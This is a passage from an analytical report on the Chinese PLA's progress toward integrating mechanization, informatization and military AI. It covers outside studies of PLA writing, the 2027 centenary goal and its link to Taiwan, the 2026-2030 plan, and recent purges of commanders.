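But the attacker still has to find the ship. The same review describes Chinese worries about detecting ships at sea and about telling warships from civilian vessels in crowded waters. A hypersonic missile's speed doesn't help identify the right ship. The missile also needs good sensors and guidance to find its target within those last 10 kilometres. Mechanization can therefore reduce the information an attack needs, but the attacker must still detect and identify the ship first.

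### What outside studies found

Four studies from outside China help test these positions, though all four rely on publications by Chinese authors rather than access to the PLA's systems.

| Study | Material | Period covered | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan (CNA) | 52 articles from six Chinese outlets, coded by theme | October 2017 to December 2020 | Newspaper articles say little about technical problems |
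| Bresnick (CSET) | 130 journal articles, with a close reading of 59 that discuss obstacles | 2020 to 2022 | PLA affiliates wrote only 20 of the 59 |
| Takagi | About 370 articles on military theory in the PLA's newspaper, 132 of them mentioning military AI | 2023 | A single newspaper |
| Wang and colleagues (RAND) | More than 100 articles from 16 journals and the news media | January 2024 to July 2025 | Some journals offered only abstracts |

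The most persistent complaint is about **data**. Of the 52 articles in the CNA sample, 31 discuss data, algorithms or computing power, and some writers call data the "new oil". In the journal articles that Bresnick read, writers at the Dalian Naval Academy say that the Chinese military still records some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. Others point out that China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and that exercises are less intense than combat. In Takagi's sample, writers add that reconnaissance and intercepted messages produce plenty of material, but without labels that identify its contents for a machine. Wang and colleagues found that real-world data was still scarce and poorly integrated in 2024 and 2025, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat.

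Informatization would fix only part of this. The PLA can scan its paper records and the services can agree on formats, but networks cannot supply data from a war China has not fought. PLA researchers therefore propose using simulated data and algorithms that learn from small samples. That is work on AI itself, and postponing it until the networks are complete would make little sense.

The evidence on **networks** more strongly supports putting informatization first. Experts in the CSET review say military links often lack the bandwidth and speed for video and other heavy traffic. Information often stays on the platform that collected it because sending it to a processing centre in real time is "impossible". Underwater vehicles have even greater difficulty. The RAND researchers found that PLA engineers were still working on bandwidth, delay and interference several years later, and concluded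 that adequate communication was not yet a solved problem.

That conclusion is reasonable, but every army has engineers who write papers about unsolved problems, and a paper on bandwidth doesn't show how bad the PLA's radios are. Bresnick's method has a similar weakness. He counts Chinese authors' recommendations as evidence of shortcomings because criticizing the PLA may hurt their careers. This is sensible, but it could make the PLA look weaker than it is, since people also recommend improvements to things that already work.

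**Standards and testing** get less attention in the newspapers than data does, but they may matter as much. In the CSET review, experts complain that developers build systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions", without common standards for data or for unmanned vessels. They also say that no one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and that the tests can be dangerous. A drone that passes alone may fail in a swarm, so testers have to examine the swarm as well. AMS authors had asked for common data formats in 2019, so the PLA had known about part of the problem for years. The RAND study has little on testing, apart from a 2025 design for a platform to combine test data from different kinds of equipment, so it is unclear how far the PLA has dealt with this since 2022.

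Some of the findings are out of date. The 2023 articles that Takagi read describe the limits of early ChatGPT, such as its inability to update itself in real time, and are a poor guide to what language models can do now. Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications discussed several AI systems working together only in conceptual terms. But they cite a state television report from January 2026 in which researchers at the National University of Defense Technology tested swarm software on real drones, with one operator controlling more than 200. The televised test doesn't prove that the swarm would survive jamming, but it shows that the work has moved beyond theory.

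The PLA has not waited to finish its networks before seeking AI, either. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to study what it wants from AI in command, communications, surveillance and targeting. These requests show what the PLA hopes to buy, not what it has, but they are better evidence of its priorities than opinion articles.

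The studies offer less support for leapfrogging. Several articles in the CNA sample say that AI could help the PLA catch up with or surpass the US military. Many of the experts in the CSET review agree, though most experts in that review also thought the United States was ahead. Takagi found writers who accept that AI has serious limits but expect new forms of war to make many old problems irrelevant. One of them compares this to London in the early twentieth century, where the problem of manure from 300,000 horses seemed insoluble until the motor car replaced them. But the PLA's AI will still need data and, for most purposes, links to carry it.

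In *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*, a study from a Taiwanese defence institute, Chai Wen-chung and Hsieh Pei-shiue (2024) take a more modest view of what AI could do for the PLA. They do not expect China to overtake the United States in military AI in the short term, partly because of US technology restrictions. But they think the PLA could narrow the gap by concentrating on particular kinds of operation, or by combining existing equipment in new tactics.

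## What does the 2027 goal require, and how far has the PLA got?

The centenary goal (建军一百年奋斗目标) is a set of military aims that the Party wants the PLA to meet by 2027, a hundred years after its founding on 1 August 1927. One aim is the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. The leadership has published the aims only in general terms, so outsiders know roughly what the PLA is working on but not what would count as success. US officials say the goal includes being able to win a war over Taiwan, but China's public plans do not mention this.

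### What the Party announced

The Fifth Plenum introduced the goal in October 2020 with an instruction to "ensure" its achievement in 2027 (确保2027年实现建军百年奋斗目标). The communiqué of 29 October, as the Lowy Institute paraphrases it, also called for loyalty to the Party, training for war and a stronger ability to defend China's sovereignty, security and development interests. The PLA already had these duties, so the wording left unclear what was special about 2027.

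Ren Guoqiang, the Defence Ministry spokesman, went further on 26 November, the day he declared mechanization "basically" achieved. Hart and colleagues report that he gave the goal four elements:

1. Accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization.
2. Speed up the modernization of doctrine, organization, personnel, and weapons and equipment.
3. Put quality first and use resources efficiently.
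4. Strengthen national defence and the economy together. This relies partly on "military-civil fusion", the policy of linking civilian industry and research with the armed forces.

None of these was new. In their study of the formula, 莊 and colleagues call integrated development the foremost aim of the goal, but Ren only listed it first. Xi does not mention integrated development in the published main points of his 30 July 2021 speech about the goal. In *Meet the Centenary Goal of the Armed Forces*, Xi (2023) asks for self-reliance in technology and better strategic management and personnel planning. He also asks local governments to help find jobs for the spouses of military personnel.

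Xi also says that the actual tasks are in the armed forces' own development plan for 2021 to 2025. Outsiders have seen little of that plan. The Pentagon's annual report on China, the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), concludes that Beijing has not made significant requirements of the goal public. It also dates the goal to an expanded meeting of the Central Military Commission in late 2019, about a year before the plenum. The PLA's newspaper had already printed the full formula in September 2019, before the Commission set the goal.

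### The first of three steps

The PLA's two later targets are to "basically" complete its modernization by 2035 and to be a "world-class" force by mid-century. In the July 2021 speech, Xi called the centenary goal the "most crucial" of the three steps.

Chinese leaders have planned military modernization in three steps since 1997, when Jiang Zemin set stages ending in 2010, 2020 and the middle of the century. Xi revised the plan in 2017. Two steps remained after the 2020 target was declared met, and the 2027 goal became the third. In March 2021 Xi told military delegates to the legislature that the new three-step plan started that year.

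Senior Colonel Li Haitao of NDU had explained the goal in the same way on 14 December 2020, in a Defence Ministry article that Hart and colleagues cite. Li described 2027, 2035 and mid-century as the ends of three successive stages. His description clarifies the timetable but does not specify what a commander should have ready by 2027. Little other NDU writing on the goal is public.

### Does 2027 mean a fully modern army?

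Many newspapers took 2027 as the deadline for completing the PLA's modernization. South China Morning Post's *China vows to build 'fully modern army' by 2027* reported this as a new goal and cited analysts who expected the PLA to be on a par with the US military. The *Hindustan Times* printed a similar claim, and Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, wrote that Beijing now intended to complete its modernization by 2027.

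The Chinese wording does not support this. The sentence about 2027 refers to the "centenary goal" and mentions neither full modernization nor the United States. The five-year plan of March 2021 also kept 2035 as the target for basic modernization, which would make no sense if the PLA were going to be fully modern by 2027.

The mistake is understandable, because the communiqué did call for faster modernization and the English edition of the *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, made the same claim. The Party had moved a deadline forward, but earlier. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Declares World-Class Ambitions with 'Strongest Army' Benchmark*, Xi's three steps brought basic modernization forward from mid-century to 2035. The 2035 target was already in his 2017 report.

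The Heritage Foundation reads the goal more narrowly, as full mechanization and informatization by 2027. This reading at least concerns the right programmes, but it adds "fully" and leaves out intelligentization. Heritage's commentary is more useful on the practical problem, describing an army in which some units had drones and data links while others were still replacing towed guns with self-propelled ones. Faster informatization would therefore need a much smaller force, a much bigger budget or an easier definition of an "informatized" unit. When the ministry made its declaration on mechanization two days after the commentary, outsiders could not tell whether anyone had relaxed the standard.

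Hart and colleagues and the Lowy Institute read 2027 as a new marker on an unchanged timetable, which fits the text best. But they wrote within five months of the plenum and may have underestimated how much the goal contained. The Lowy commentary quotes Taylor Fravel, a specialist on Chinese strategy at MIT, who thought that "so far" 2027 did not appear to be a new benchmark. Since then, Xi has called the 2027 goal the most crucial step, and US officials have traced it to a meeting of the PLA's top command. The goal therefore probably does more than mark an anniversary, although the dates for full modernization did not move.

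### Is 2027 a date for attacking Taiwan?

Public discussion of 2027 often confuses a date by which an army must be able to attack with a date on which it will attack. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then head of US Indo-Pacific Command, told Congress that the threat from China could manifest "in the next six years". He did not name 2027, as the Jamestown Foundation's *The Three Pillars Underpinning the 2027 Centennial Military Building Goal* points out, but many people added six to 2021 and connected the result with the PLA's centenary.

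US military sources have since been more direct about capability. *PLA Aerospace Power*, a primer from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, states that Xi has "explicitly directed" the PLA to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027. No such order appears in Xi's published speech or in the five-year plans, so if he gave it, he did so in private. Even then, his aim could be to attack Taiwan, to deter it from declaring independence or to frighten it into negotiating.

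The Department of War bases its own account on three "strategic capabilities" that the PLA has linked to the goal:

- **Strategic decisive victory** (战略决胜) likely means being able to win a war at an acceptable cost. The war in question is probably one over Taiwan in which the United States takes part.
- **Strategic counterbalance** (战略制衡) likely means having enough nuclear and other strategic weapons to deter or restrain the United States.
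- **Strategic deterrence and control** (战略慑控) likely means keeping other countries from joining in or exploiting the war.

The three terms come from the PLA, but the explanations come from the Pentagon's analysts, who qualify them with "likely" and "probably". In the executive summary, the analysts drop these qualifiers and state that Beijing expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The more cautious version is the better guide. The analysts also note that Chinese media have linked the goal to bringing Taiwan's leaders to the negotiating table on Beijing's terms, which would be coercion but might not involve an invasion.

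The Party's recent public plans deal with Taiwan separately from the military goal and give no date for unification. In February 2025, officials left the "peaceful development" of relations with Taiwan out of a policy statement, which the Pentagon's analysts saw as a sign of growing pressure. But the phrase is in the heading of the Taiwan section in both the Party's recommendations of October 2025 and the plan of March 2026. That weakens this evidence, though the analysts also relied on China's large military operations around the island.

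NDU's textbook predates the public goal, and Wuthnow's account of the new edition mentions no timetable for attacking Taiwan. This is weak evidence that no date has been set, because a government that had chosen one would be very unlikely to publish it in a textbook or a five-year plan.

Analysts also disagree about whether war is the PLA's main concern. Timothy Heath of RAND has suggested that the PLA's modernization has more to do with keeping the Party in power. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026), an article from the US Marine Corps University, uses PLA publications and activities to argue the opposite.

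### The plan for 2026 to 2030

The Party repeated the goal and the formula at its plenum in October 2025. The official English text, *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China*, translates the formula as integrated military development "through mechanization, informatization, and the application of intelligent technologies". This makes the three processes sound like means of integrating something else, whereas in Chinese they are the things to be integrated.

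Geopolitechs' *A Quick Reading of the CCP Four Plenary Session Communiqués* highlights a phrase added to the military passage, 边斗争、边备战、边建设, meaning that the PLA should struggle, prepare for war and build itself up at the same time. This could make integration harder because, for example, a destroyer on patrol near Taiwan cannot also be in a shipyard getting new computers.

The government submitted the draft five-year plan to the legislature on 5 March 2026. Nishanth P (2026), in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, reports that the legislature adopted it a week later, at the end of its session. The title of the military part of the Chinese government's *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026) calls for achieving the centenary goal "on schedule" (如期). The published outline, the Chinese government's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*, keeps that title.

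The draft covers all four of Ren's elements. Its formula again uses the verb "accelerate", which Xi had changed to "persist in" at the 2022 Party Congress. For mechanization, the PLA is to upgrade its traditional combat forces. For informatization, it is to develop its networks and make more use of data. For intelligentization, it is to speed up work on unmanned and intelligent forces and on ways to counter them. The plan therefore still includes older equipment, though the draft does not specify how much money it will get.

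In 2020, Ren's second element covered doctrine, organization, personnel and equipment. The 2026 draft adds "military governance" (军事治理), which includes budgets, procurement and the supervision of large projects. It also includes a better system for collecting statistics on the PLA's development and evaluating it. PLA officials probably have some internal way to measure progress, but they have not published it.

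The military part of the draft has no figures, although the same draft sets targets of 22.4 billion cubic metres for the timber standing in China's forests and 0.6 for the efficiency of irrigation. A measurable goal for integration might be that nine brigades in ten can pass a target from their own drones to another service's missiles within two minutes. Armies have good reasons to keep such numbers secret, but without published figures the leadership can declare the goal met in 2027, much as the ministry declared mechanization "basically" achieved in 2020. Hart and colleagues expected celebrations in August 2027, probably with a parade, a few weeks before a Party Congress, so Xi will have a strong political reason to announce success.

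### How far has the PLA got?

In its latest assessment, from 23 December 2025, the Pentagon says the PLA "continues to make steady progress" towards its 2027 goals. During 2024 the PLA practised parts of a possible campaign against Taiwan, including striking targets at sea and on land and blocking ports. The Pentagon estimates that Chinese strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from China. It also says China's announced defence budget has nearly doubled since Xi's first full year as Party leader.

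This evidence is about a war over Taiwan and bears only indirectly on integration. A military could build many more missiles and practise a blockade while its services still struggled to share data. The most relevant part of the assessment concerns "multi-domain precision warfare", which PLA authors began to describe in 2021 as their core operational concept. A single network would link sensors and commanders across all the services, and AI would sort the data quickly enough to find weak points in the US military's system. Ships, aircraft and missiles would then attack those points. The concept needs mechanization, informatization and intelligentization at once, so it suggests what integrated development is for. It describes how the PLA wants to fight, however, and isn't evidence that it can do so now.

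The PLA has also changed its doctrine and training, with NDU directly involved. The joint operations outline of November 2020 was the first of a new generation of doctrine, replacing one from 1999, and the PLA is now issuing dozens of more detailed texts under it. In 2021 NDU rebuilt its course for joint commanders around the new doctrine. In at least one revised course, officers must complete three scenarios in the role of a theatre commander, who directs forces from several services. These course changes are better evidence of NDU's contribution to the goal than Li Haitao's article, although completing a course does not show that an officer could command in a war.

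Other assessments differ mainly in whether they emphasize the pace of modernization or the PLA's remaining shortfall. The China Aerospace Studies Institute sees no sign that modernization is slowing, and the Marine Corps University article concludes that the PLA has yet to reach its 2027 benchmark.

Chinese state media have also described an aim that does not depend on a single war. According to *The Chinese PLA @ 99* (2026), a commentary from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, a Xinhua explainer of 3 August 2026 contrasts the old idea of raising troops for a thousand days to use them for one day with the new idea of using them on all thousand. The commentary connects this with long patrols and "grey-zone" operations, which put pressure on an opponent without starting a war. A force in constant use needs reliable engines, spare parts and repair yards, so mechanization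 would still matter a great deal even if the PLA solved its problems with AI.

### What do the removals of senior officers change?

The Party is removing many of the PLA's commanders while the PLA pursues the 2027 goal. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, lists widespread removals of generals and admirals, some not previously public, among the Pentagon's main findings. At the October 2025 plenum, the Party made Zhang Shengmin, who had run the PLA's anti-corruption body, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission.

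In a speech to military delegates on 7 March 2026, Xi linked the removals to the 2027 goal, as 梅 (2026) reported for Xinhua. He said the PLA had to keep strengthening Party control over the military to meet the goal on schedule. He also said the armed forces must have no one disloyal to the Party and nowhere for the corrupt to hide, and told the PLA to closely monitor spending, officers' use of power, and quality control. The mention of quality control suggests a worry that the PLA has not always received the equipment it paid for.

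If so, its reports of progress may be too optimistic. Suppose an officer took a bribe to approve a faulty data link. The unit would be recorded as informatized, but its commander might discover in an exercise, or in a war, that the link does not work. Punishing the officer should improve later purchases, but someone still has to find and replace the faulty equipment already in service.

Removing commanders also causes problems. Joint operations depend on officers who understand the other services, and replacements need time to learn. Frightened officers may avoid decisions or hide bad news, which would make it harder to fix problems found in exercises. It is unclear how far the removals have reached NDU.

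So far, the Pentagon does not think the removals have stopped the PLA's progress. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, sums up its finding as "simultaneous disruption and progress". But much of the Pentagon's report covers 2024, and counts of ships, missiles and exercises may not reveal damage to command. The effect of losing a staff's most experienced officers is hard to see from outside until that staff has to run a large operation.
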